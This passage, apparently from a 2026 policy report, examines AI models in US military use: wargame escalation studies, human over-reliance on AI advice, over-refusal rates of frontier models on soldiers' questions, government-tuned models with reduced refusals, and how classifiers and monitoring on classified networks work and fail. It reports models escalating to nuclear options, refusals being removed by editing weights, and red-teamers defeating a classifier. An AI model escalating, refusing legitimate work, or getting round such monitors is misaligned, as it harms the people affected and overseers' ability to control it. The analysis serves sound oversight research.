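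Other critics dispute why the models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, suggest that the published literature on nuclear strategy is the cause, because it covers threats and resolve much more than how to back down. They add that such games show how models behave but very little about how people would. League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran their own game in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* and twice saw the models find a way out of the crisis. The game turned nuclear only when they gave one side the explicit aim of settling the dispute on its own terms. They suspect that the objective matters more than the model, but they had only three cases with a few runs each. Their players could also write their own moves instead of picking from a list, and League and Dawson admit that they can't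 tell which difference mattered.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, avoided some of these problems by asking separate questions. They gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios in thousands of variations, and asked each question five times. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. This is far below the 95% of games in Payne's study, although a long game offers many more chances to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

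The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%), though some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

None of these experiments closely resembles what the Department is known to do with the models. A staff officer who asks a model for a list of options is not giving it control of a country, and the United States has said that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues also warn that a deployed system, with its own instructions, documents and tools, may behave differently and needs its own evaluation. The results are most relevant to using models for advice. Military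 orders normally contain an objective and a deadline, both of which seemed to make models more aggressive, so a planner who pastes an order into a prompt may get more forceful options than the situation calls for. Asking the same question several times would at least show how much the recommendation varies.

### Whether people catch the mistakes

The value of having a person review the model's advice before anyone acts on it depends largely on how well people spot bad advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from an earlier survey in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wing and tail shape whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that was sometimes wrong, presented as coming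 from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

When the algorithm was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers told them the adviser had been extensively tested. This is sensible if the description is true, but it means that an official phrase such as "secure for operational use" could lead soldiers to trust answers that nobody has tested.

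Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they treat as a sign of too much distrust. The figure probably overstates the problem. It is based on about as many trials as there were easier rounds with algorithmic advice, so it seems to include people who were right from the start and had no reason to switch.

The cadets completed a short survey, whereas an analyst may have to judge AI output at the end of a night shift. The cadets' task was also unusually easy to check because the aircraft was in front of them. An analyst who receives a summary of 400 documents would have to open the documents to check it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Over-reliance is therefore likely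 to be worse with summaries than with aircraft. It may also grow as models improve. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. In the fifty-step example, a reviewer who catches nine faults in ten could catch only half with a better model.

### Human error as the comparison

League and Dawson argue that AI in wargames should be judged against human play, not perfection, and the same is true of most military tasks. The people who tried the original questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, alone and with only a notepad, got 91% right. Twelve of the 18 models did better on a single try, even though Kelly and colleagues had chosen questions that most people could answer and at least one model had failed. Nobody asked the people to answer repeatedly, but someone who is right 91% of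 the time would get four different questions in a row right only about 68% of the time.

People also make fatal mistakes that a machine would have prevented. Kahn and colleagues recount that when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. People are not reliably calmer than models in a crisis, either. In the simulations in *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), both human participants and models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. However, Jensen and colleagues cite a wargame about the United States and China in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

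A model and a person with the same error rate would not be equally safe. Officers differ in background and temperament, so their mistakes tend to differ, while every copy of a model has the same biases, as League and Dawson point out. A flaw in one model could produce the same wrong answer at the same time in every headquarters that uses it.

People and models fail at different things. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, people did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the models' weakest tasks, though people found them easy. A person who recounts the vehicles may therefore be a better check on a model than a second model, and a model may be the better check on a person's reasoning.

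## Refusals and models tuned for government work

Refusal is the safeguard closest to the model, and developers build it in through training. A new language model has only learned to predict text, so it will continue bomb-making instructions as readily as a recipe. The developer describes how the model should behave in a document such as Claude's Constitution (Anthropic) or the Model Spec (OpenAI). Company employees write most of these documents, with some outside consultation, according to Lawfare.

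The developer then shows the model many example requests with good answers, some of which are refusals. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, until the model gives similar answers. In a further stage, people or other models rate its answers, and training favours the kind that score well. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* that developers put heavy effort into choosing the examples.

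This training gives the model a tendency to refuse requests that resemble the ones it learned to refuse, rather than a list of forbidden requests it can consult. The resemblance can be superficial. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B declined some questions about when a unit may fire, apparently because of terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent".

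Such caution makes sense for a public chatbot. Few of its users need to know how to defeat a tank's armour, and some who ask may be dangerous, so refusing them all does little harm. A document marked "secret" in a public chat window is probably a leak. On a classified network, the same question comes from an officer whose unit faces tanks, and nearly every document has such a marking. A model with only its public training may refuse both the officer's question and requests involving marked documents.

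### How often models refuse military questions

FitzGerald and colleagues work at EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models. They had US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, write 221 realistic questions that soldiers might commonly ask and that a model might consider unsafe. They then put the questions to 31 public models. The results for one model from each of the four companies with 2025 prototype agreements were:

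| Model | Answered | Refused | Avoided the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |

The remaining 3% of Claude Opus 4.5's replies were mostly blank, probably because of a separate filter. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest refusal rate, at 98.2%. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 42% of the questions when set to answer immediately and 83% when set to reason first.

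These rates are much higher than a typical soldier would see, because the veterans chose questions that they expected models to refuse. Every model answered a larger share of a second set of 1,500 questions, which other AI models had written as variations on the first. EdgeRunner also has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models are unsuitable. Developers have since released successors to the models in the table, and FitzGerald and colleagues did not test the versions adjusted for government.

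In the study by Johns and colleagues, refusals were rare, and models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 refused almost no questions. The questions asked what the rules require, and the researchers had removed violent wording by hand to avoid setting off refusals. They also counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal, so some of the refusals may have been badly formatted answers. The two studies suggest that models will readily explain the rules on using force but often refuse questions closer to using it. Johns and colleagues warn that even rare refusals matter, because they tend to occur on high-stakes questions, such as when a unit may open fire or how to treat detainees.

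### Two errors that pull against each other

A model can refuse a legitimate request or fulfil a forbidden one. Reducing the first error usually increases the second. Suppose a headquarters sends a model 10,000 requests, of which 9,900 are legitimate and 100 are forbidden. The invented figures below show how three versions of the model might handle them.

| Version | Legitimate requests refused | Forbidden requests fulfilled |
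| --- | --- | --- |
| Public | 990 (10%) | 5 (5%) |
| Somewhat loosened | 198 (2%) | 20 (20%) |
| Greatly loosened | 20 (0.2%) | 60 (60%) |

Moving from the public version to the greatly loosened one prevents 970 wrong refusals but lets through 55 more forbidden requests. Better training can reduce both errors if it teaches the model to distinguish, for example, a question about treating blast injuries from a question about causing them. If a developer publishes only a lower refusal rate, outsiders cannot tell whether the model has become better at making such distinctions or simply refuses fewer requests of every kind.

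Users are also much more likely to report a mistaken refusal than help the model should not have given. An analyst notices a refusal at once and can complain, but someone who gets help with a forbidden task has no reason to tell anyone. If a developer adjusts a model mainly in response to customers' complaints, it will probably become more permissive, even if nobody intends to weaken its limits.

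### Why the text does not show authority

Whether a request is legitimate often depends on facts that are not in the text. An analyst may ask a model to trace a phone's movements over the past month. The same request could be routine work if the phone belongs to a foreign officer and unlawful if it belongs to an American and no court has approved the search.

One question in the study by Johns and colleagues concerns an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. Under the law of war, the unit may attack only if it takes feasible precautions and that harm is not excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. A model that helps to plan such an attack has to use the estimate of military advantage without verifying it.

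Developers of public chatbots have good reason to train their models to give little weight to a user's claim to be an intelligence officer with the necessary clearance, because anyone can type it, including people with bad intentions. On a classified network the claim is usually true, since people need a clearance to get in, and this is a good reason to make a government model refuse less. But a clearance only lets a person see secrets, and does not authorise everything he might do with them. The software around the model could help by supplying each user's verified role, though a role would not show whether a court had approved a particular search.

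The model may also be given only part of a task. Mass surveillance could consist of thousands of routine requests to match names in one table with addresses in another, none of which looks improper by itself. Refusals are therefore better at stopping a plainly forbidden request, such as one for help making a nerve agent, than at enforcing the limit on domestic surveillance that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted.

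### Claude Gov and its counterparts

A government-tuned model is a commercial model that the developer has adjusted for government work. Teaching it about military matters is not enough to stop it refusing, so a developer who wants fewer refusals has to train for that specifically. After EdgeRunner trained gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models, for military work, the model still refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions, compared with 97.0% for the original.

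In 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies working in classified environments. Anthropic wrote that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", understand intelligence and defence documents better, and are more proficient in languages important to national security. It had built them using feedback from government customers, and agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using them.

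Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the government in March, describes a broader change. The company wrote that Claude Gov is less likely to refuse requests that would be off limits for civilians, such as those involving classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. It had also added government terms to its usage policy that permit the analysis of lawfully collected foreign intelligence. Anthropic had an incentive in court to stress how much it had accommodated the military, but the two descriptions are compatible. The model cannot enforce the condition that intelligence be lawfully collected, because an intercepted email looks the same however an agency obtained it.

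Anthropic's announcement contains little about safety testing beyond the assurance that Claude Gov went through "the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". It gives no scores or refusal rates and mentions no outside testers. The assurance is also hard to interpret. A test designed for the public version would presumably count some of the help Claude Gov gives as a failure, so Anthropic must have either accepted a worse score or changed what counts as a pass. The complaint does identify one gap, stating that Claude "has not been trained or tested" for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight.

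Less is public about Google's arrangement. Its classified agreement requires it to "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request", according to 9to5Google. This wording could cover anything from switching off a filter to retraining Gemini, and it does not show that the government has asked for either. It also does not specify who would test Gemini after a change. The Information first reported the deal, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes it as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly called the terms "shameful".

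OpenAI's counterpart seems to be the "OpenAI Mission Models" named in its contract papers. The company did not mention them in its February announcement of its classified agreement, and the public learned of them from a disputed document.

### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

In September 2026 The Intercept published findings from more than 400 pages of contract papers, which it obtained by suing the government under the Freedom of Information Act. One paper, labelled P00003, expanded OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. It listed work that OpenAI would deliver, including the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* quotes the definition of these models, which are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, signed by OpenAI and the government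 on 6 February, indicates that the company agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the paper appeared to be an earlier draft by the Department, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the Department had agreed to remove it. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft.

The government's account changed over several days. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Department of War first confirmed the paper was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation because the Department needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to Michael's office, then suggested the paper might be a draft, but said he was unsure what it was. Days later the lawyer said it "was not the final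 version" and the correct one would follow, but gave no date. A Department spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

Both sides now deny that the phrase is in force, but neither denies that the Department asked for it, and OpenAI says the Department proposed it. The request also fits an earlier Reuters report, cited by CGTN (2026), that the Department was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic to offer their tools on classified networks without the usual restrictions. The paper signed on 6 February does not show whether OpenAI accepted the phrase, because the Department could have removed it from P00003 before the company signed. The promised final version would settle the question. The contract of 27 February, which covers classified networks, still has the Mission Models heading, but the government has blacked out all the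 text below it. OpenAI therefore appears to have agreed to work on specialised models, with unknown limits.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model being used". That is possible, but a model that answered every legitimate question and refused only the rare forbidden one would also have a minimal refusal rate. To rule out a model that refused nothing, the contract would need a separate limit on how many forbidden requests the model fulfills, and the published definition has none.

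In its February announcement, OpenAI said it was not giving the Department "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. It also claimed that other AI companies had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It did not name the companies, but Anthropic was the obvious target because Claude had until then been the only frontier model on the classified networks. Anthropic's own descriptions of Claude Gov support the claim that guardrails were reduced, but not that they were removed.

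OpenAI's promise is also narrower than it sounds. A model can have safety training and still refuse very little, so OpenAI could keep the promise even under the wording it says it rejected. In September, Evans told The Intercept that OpenAI's tools refuse uses that cross the company's red lines (*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026).

### Whether a military model should refuse at all

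FitzGerald and colleagues argue that a model must not refuse a soldier's legitimate question. Military action is inherently violent, they write, and soldiers often have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. They want developers to build military models from the start without the training that causes these refusals. Michael made a more political version of the argument when he told CNBC that a company's "policy preference that is baked into the model" could leave troops with ineffective weapons and body armour, according to Gizmodo. The Department holds that a supplier should have no veto, and he was applying that view to a model's training.

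The government briefly proposed a similar rule for civilian purchases. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, published a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Under the clause, an AI system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses because of its supplier's discretionary policies, but suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, where trained refusals are stored. The rule might therefore have removed filters while leaving many refusals in place. GSA dropped the rule from a revised draft in June after industry criticized the March version, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

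The argument against refusals is convincing for legitimate questions, which nobody wants a military model to refuse, but weaker for forbidden ones. American service members have a duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders, and a commander who gives such an order needs subordinates to carry it out. If a model does the work of twenty analysts, fewer people are in a position to object. Even FitzGerald and colleagues would remove only the refusals that prevent soldiers from carrying out a mission, and would keep many of a model's other safety behaviours.

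Refusals also have a practical advantage, because they are part of the model and every copy includes them. The classifiers that screen requests run alongside the model, and whoever operates the computers can switch them off. A contract is useful only if someone notices a breach. If the Department copied a model onto a drone with no connection to the model's developer, trained refusals might be the developer's only technical safeguard still working. FitzGerald and colleagues put blank replies in a separate category because the filters that probably caused them are much easier to change or remove than the model's own behaviour.

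However, a customer who holds the weights can remove much of that behaviour too. FitzGerald and colleagues altered their military version of gpt-oss-20b and raised the share of the veterans' questions it answered from 3% to 69.5%, while its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of only 2%. A version that answered 93% of the questions scored 14% lower on those tasks. The Department can make such changes to the open-source models that some of its suppliers provide. With a closed model such as Claude or ChatGPT, it would normally need the developer's help, so whether the refusals remain depends on what the developer agrees to change.

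## Cloud hosting, classifiers and monitoring

Trained refusals stay with a model wherever it runs, but the other technical safeguards are separate programs around it, so they depend on where the model runs and who operates the machines. OpenAI relied heavily on these separate safeguards when it defended its classified agreement. It calls them and its safety training together its "safety stack". It also promised to deploy its models only in the cloud, meaning data centres that users reach over a network. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman told employees OpenAI would keep control over how to implement the safeguards, which models to deploy and where.

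### The path of one request

Suppose an analyst at a military headquarters asks a model to summarise forty intercepted messages and list everyone named in them. The table below shows the likely path of her request through a deployment like OpenAI's. The published parts of the agreement cover only some of these steps. The rest is inference from commercial services and normal practice on government networks.

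| Step | What it checks | Who can see the result | What happens on a flag | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Login and permissions | Her identity, her clearance and which messages she may open | Government administrators | No access | Inferred from government practice |
| Input classifier | Whether the request resembles a forbidden kind | Unknown, possibly OpenAI's cleared staff | A block, a switch to a less capable model, or only a record | OpenAI documents that it runs classifiers; their position and powers are inferred |
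| Model | Whether the request resembles those it learned to refuse | The analyst | A refusal | OpenAI documents that its models have safety training |
| Output classifier | The answer, read together with the request | Unknown, as for the input classifier | The answer stops partway, or the system records it | Inferred from commercial practice |
| Log | Nothing; it stores the request, the answer and any scores | Government administrators; OpenAI's access is unknown | The exchange joins a queue for review | Inferred from commercial practice |
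| Human review | Whether the exchange really broke a rule | The reviewers and whoever they report to | Dismissal, a report, or a change to the classifier | OpenAI documents cleared researchers "in the loop"; their reading of individual exchanges is inferred |

A government network has the analyst's name, unit and clearance and could pass these to the classifiers, but there is no public evidence that any deployment does so.

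According to SC Media, OpenAI says it may respond to a flagged request on its commercial services by withholding the answer, sending the request to a safer or weaker model, or referring the case for enforcement. Both software and people review cases, considering severity and repetition. The company has banned the accounts of hacking groups through this process. For a military officer, a report to a commander or government lawyer seems more likely than a ban, but the published terms don't specify who would receive it.

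OpenAI claims that its arrangement will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, "including running and updating classifiers". Its contract of 27 February has a section called "System Oversight" that may explain how, but the government blacked out all of that section's text before releasing the contract to The Intercept. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section. This is weak evidence that their arrangements differ from OpenAI's, because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts.

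### How a classifier works, and how well

A developer can build a classifier from written rules about what is allowed and what is forbidden. A large model generates many examples of both, and the developer trains a smaller model on them to tell the two apart. The smaller model scores each new exchange, and the system acts when the score is above a threshold set by the developer.

Anthropic has published results for classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that the first version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 public conversations and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported a system that flagged 0.05% of public traffic in a "shadow deployment", in which the classifier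 scored real exchanges without blocking any.

The newer system works in two stages. The first checks the model's internal activity, which is computed anyway as the model writes, so the check adds almost no computation. Exchanges it flags go to a second stage, which combines the same kind of signal with a separate small language model that reads the request and answer together. The first stage can flag exchanges on weak evidence because a flag only leads to a closer look. In an earlier version of this design, which used language models for both stages, about 10% of traffic went to the second.

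The final system needs about a fortieth of the computing power of a single strong classifier that reads everything. Combined with the figures for the first version, this implies that the system adds roughly 1% to the computing power needed to run the model. The reduction could matter on a classified network, where a company can't use spare machines from its public service.

The classifiers also held up fairly well against deliberate attack. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system, and none found a single method that made it answer all eight forbidden test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. The earlier two-stage version was less secure. Expert testers outside the main programme found a general way to defeat it, though Cunningham and colleagues report that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

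These results are encouraging for enforcing a limit on nerve-agent recipes, but they are only loosely relevant to the limits that the companies and the Department are disputing. The classifiers covered a technical subject with a distinctive vocabulary, and the tests did not include domestic surveillance or the control of weapons. OpenAI's announcement gives no accuracy figures for the classifiers it promised.

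The low rate of false alarms may not carry over either, because soldiers in chemical defence units discuss nerve agents more often than the public does. Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds to allow up to 5% more false alarms on a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 0.5% on longer everyday conversations. A military unit's questions could resemble the first group more than the second.

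In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The court did not say whether the refusals came from a classifier or from the model's training.

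### Why most alarms are false

Like the filter in the earlier example, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. A second invented example shows how this affects the people who have to read the alarms. A classified service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are forbidden. The classifier catches 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

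| Invented example | Forbidden requests | Proper requests | All requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 95 | about 1,000 | about 1,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 998,900 | about 998,905 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of about 1,095 alarms, or about 9%, are real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *b* is the share of requests that are forbidden, *d* is the share of forbidden requests that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of proper requests that it wrongly flags. Better detection hardly helps, since the share would still be about 9% if the classifier caught all 100 forbidden requests. Halving the false alarms would raise it to 16%. For half the alarms to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one proper request in 10,500.

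A million requests a day is possible for the Department as a whole. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) reports 3 million users of the unclassified platform, who would reach that total if each sent one request every three days. The Department counted 1.3 million users three months later, so OpenAI probably meant everyone entitled to use the platform. Classified traffic is presumably much lower, which would mean fewer alarms, but the same percentage of them would be false if misuse were equally rare.

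On a classified network, the alarms have to be read by people with clearances. At five minutes each, 1,095 alarms a day take 91 hours to read, which would occupy about 15 people for six hours each. Cleared reviewers are scarce and slow to replace. Anthropic's clearance as a company, which let it support top secret projects, took 18 months of vetting.

If the service had only four reviewers, they could read 288 alarms a day. Picking at random, they would find about 25 of the 95 real ones. The system would therefore identify about 25% of forbidden requests, even though its classifier catches 95%. The reviewers would also dismiss more than ten alarms for every real one, and could fall into the habit of dismissing them all.

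They could do much better by looking at users instead of single requests. If 50,000 people share the million requests equally, an ordinary user makes 20 a day and has about a 2% chance of causing a false alarm each day. Someone who makes 50 forbidden requests causes about 47 alarms and stands out. However, false alarms also cluster, so members of a chemical defence unit might fill the top of the list of flagged users every morning. This method would also miss a single forbidden request from someone who otherwise behaves properly.

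The developer could avoid the queue by letting the classifier block requests automatically. In the example, this would stop about 1,000 legitimate requests a day, possibly including some during an operation, which Michael feared after the Venezuela raid. If the classifier only records the requests it flags, it interrupts nobody, but it can't prevent misuse until someone reads the record. A sensible compromise might be to block flagged requests automatically only where the rule is clear and the harm extreme, such as requests for help with a biological weapon, and to record the rest.

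### What the cloud gives the developer

In a cloud deployment, every request can pass through machines set up by the developer or its partner. The developer can place a classifier between the user and the model, and replace it for everyone if it proves faulty. In an edge deployment, each drone or vehicle has its own copy of the model, and a copy that is out of contact can't receive a new classifier or send back a record of what it did. In a post quoted in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026), Mulligan wrote that OpenAI's contract lets the company improve its safeguards over time.

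A developer can have a model in the cloud and still see nothing of how it is used, as happened with Claude Gov. The Department used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, on a commercial provider's cloud. On the public version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a limited monitor that gave each prompt a risk score. The monitor could not block anything or change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic could not see the scores. It is unclear whether anyone in the government read them.

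Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into a deployed model, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch" (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). It also said it could deliver updates only with the approval of the government and the cloud provider. The Department had justified blacklisting Anthropic largely by citing the danger that the company kept backdoor access to its models. By August the Department's lawyers had backed away from that argument in the California case. The appeals court in Washington still ruled in September that it was reasonable to call Claude a supply-chain risk (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026).

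OpenAI claims "full control" over its safety stack, which is much more than Anthropic had. If that is accurate, the Department has given OpenAI a kind of access that it described as dangerous for Anthropic to have. The Department may trust OpenAI more, or OpenAI's control may be narrower than it sounds and consist of choosing classifiers that government staff then install and operate. Both arrangements would fit the published wording, but OpenAI could verify anything independently only if it does have full control.

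Cloud hosting does little to prevent mass surveillance. According to Glover, an unnamed source told The Verge that mass surveillance involves so much data that it is virtually impossible outside the cloud. OpenAI's technical protection for the red line against mass surveillance therefore has to come from the model's refusals, the classifiers and the people who review the logs.

### Whether cloud-only hosting rules out autonomous weapons

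OpenAI makes a stronger claim about weapons, that the cloud deployment in its contract "would not permit powering fully autonomous weapons, as this would require edge deployment". The usual reasoning is that an enemy can jam a radio link, and a weapon that loses contact has to continue on its own or abort its mission. The US Marines want AI tools that keep running when the cloud is unavailable, according to Tucker (2026), *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running*.

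But a weapon can be fully autonomous wherever its computer is. A drone could circle above a road and send a picture to a data centre every few seconds. A model there could choose a vehicle and send back its position, and simple software on board could steer the drone to the target. The slowest common type of satellite link adds about half a second to each exchange, and the model might need a few seconds more. That delay would be far too long for stopping an incoming missile, but it would hardly matter when attacking a parked truck. Jamming the link would stop the weapon from working, but in many of the places where the United States uses drones, no enemy is able to do that.

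Cloud-only hosting therefore makes some autonomous weapons impractical and leaves others possible. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion during its negotiations, when it rejected a proposal to keep Claude in the cloud and out of the weapons themselves. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, citing The Atlantic, the company thought the boundary between cloud and edge was "less a wall and more of a gradient", because networks already connect drones on the battlefield with distant data centres.

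More likely, a remote model would choose targets that a person then approves. The Verge's source also raised this objection, pointing out that large algorithms in the cloud carry out much of the "kill chain", the sequence from finding and tracking a target to attacking it. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report from March that US Central Command used Claude in the bombardment of Iran for purposes including "target identification".

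Keeping a model in a data centre does nothing to reduce the risk that officers will trust its output too much. If an officer approves a model's list of 200 targets at 20 seconds each, the weapons are not fully autonomous, because a person decided on every attack, but the officer has spent little more than an hour judging the whole list. Michael Horowitz oversaw the Department office that rewrote its directive on autonomous weapons. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* summarises his view of the real risks as less about killer drones than about generals who trust their dashboards too much.

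Traffic to a cloud-hosted model can help show whether an analyst or a weapon is using it. A classifier could not determine this from one question about a photograph, but a weapon would probably send pictures at regular intervals through a machine's account, with no person logged in, and receive coordinates in reply. Monitoring software could detect this pattern. For this safeguard to work, the developer would need permission to monitor the traffic, and the Department would have to register which machines may connect to the model and for what purpose.

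OpenAI's promise also covers only the models it supplies under the contract. The Department can put another company's open model on a drone, and anyone can download OpenAI's own open models, such as gpt-oss-20b, which is small enough to run on a good laptop. The Department also does not seem to need a large language model to guide a drone. The Intercept noted that in August the New York Times described fully autonomous drones guided by machine-learning software on Nvidia chips. Keeping OpenAI's best models off such weapons has some value, but OpenAI can't control whether the weapons exist.

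### What the developer cannot see on a secret network

On the first day of the Iran war, a US airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the attack, he said he did not know. If a customer of a public service were suspected of something comparable, the company could often search its own records, but Anthropic had no such records for Claude Gov.

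OpenAI's cleared staff may be able to see more, but secrecy would still limit what they could do with it. A researcher who finds that a classifier missed a forbidden request probably can't show the request to colleagues without clearances, who may include most of the people who build classifiers. She might be able to tell them only that the classifier fails on a certain kind of question, and fixing it from that description is much harder than retraining it on the request itself.

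Repairs also take longer on classified networks. A company can replace a classifier on a public service the same day, but on a classified network someone has to bring the files in from outside, check them for malicious code and get permission to install them. Because secret and top secret systems are separate, they may have to do this more than once. How long this takes for a classifier is not public.

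Delay is a particular problem for the checks that Cunningham and colleagues describe, which need little compute. A classifier trained on one model's internal activity may misread that of its successor. If a new model arrives before its matching classifier, the monitoring can get worse without any visible fault. The same could happen when a developer adjusts a model for government work, since that also changes its internal activity.

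The hardest problem is deciding what to train the classifier on. On public services, developers see attempts at fraud, malware and bomb-making, and can use them as training examples. A forbidden military use may look like an analyst's ordinary work, and a classifier, like the model itself, often cannot determine from the text whether a search is lawful. Officials can supply some of the missing knowledge, as they did when Anthropic and the government built a classifier for nuclear questions, but for surveillance they would be helping a company police their own conduct.

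A shadow deployment on the classified network would show how often a classifier wrongly flags military work. The classifier could score real requests for several weeks without blocking any, and cleared reviewers could check a sample of those it flagged. The Department could then publish the false-alarm rates without revealing the requests.

Misses are harder to measure. In the invented example, only five of about 999,000 unflagged requests are forbidden, so a reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would most likely find none. Testers would have to plant forbidden requests written to look like real work and count how many the classifier caught. If the true detection rate were 95%, a test with 300 such requests would usually measure it to within about 2.5 percentage points. The result would apply only to the kinds of misuse the testers had thought of.

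## Contract terms, cleared staff and control over changes

A classifier that catches forbidden requests is useful only if the contract gives someone the right to install it and act on what it finds. A contract can also ban a use that no software can recognise, such as a routine-looking search that no court has approved. The ban works only if its wording covers the use and a company that discovers a breach has a remedy it is willing to use.

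### What the published clauses forbid

The parts of the classified agreement that OpenAI has published begin by letting the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, "operational requirements" and established safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI had little chance of avoiding this term. Hegseth's January strategy required "any lawful use" in every Department contract for AI services, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. By itself, the term excludes only uses that are already illegal. It makes an illegal use a breach of contract, so OpenAI could act without waiting for a prosecutor, but the Department's own lawyers first judge what is lawful, often in secret.

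The weapons clause bars the Department from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or Department policy "requires human control". The Department's Directive 3000.09 calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each attack, so a weapon that chose its own targets could comply with both the directive and the clause. The clause on other high-stakes decisions has the same weakness, because it covers only decisions that existing rules reserve for a person.

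OpenAI's red lines contain no such conditions. In September its spokesperson, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects those red lines, including a ban on using the technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The published clause is narrower. Either the unpublished text goes further or Evans overstated the agreement's restrictions. On weapons, OpenAI mainly argues that the clause is only one safeguard and that cloud hosting, the safety stack and its own staff would also prevent such a use.

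### The surveillance wording of 2 March

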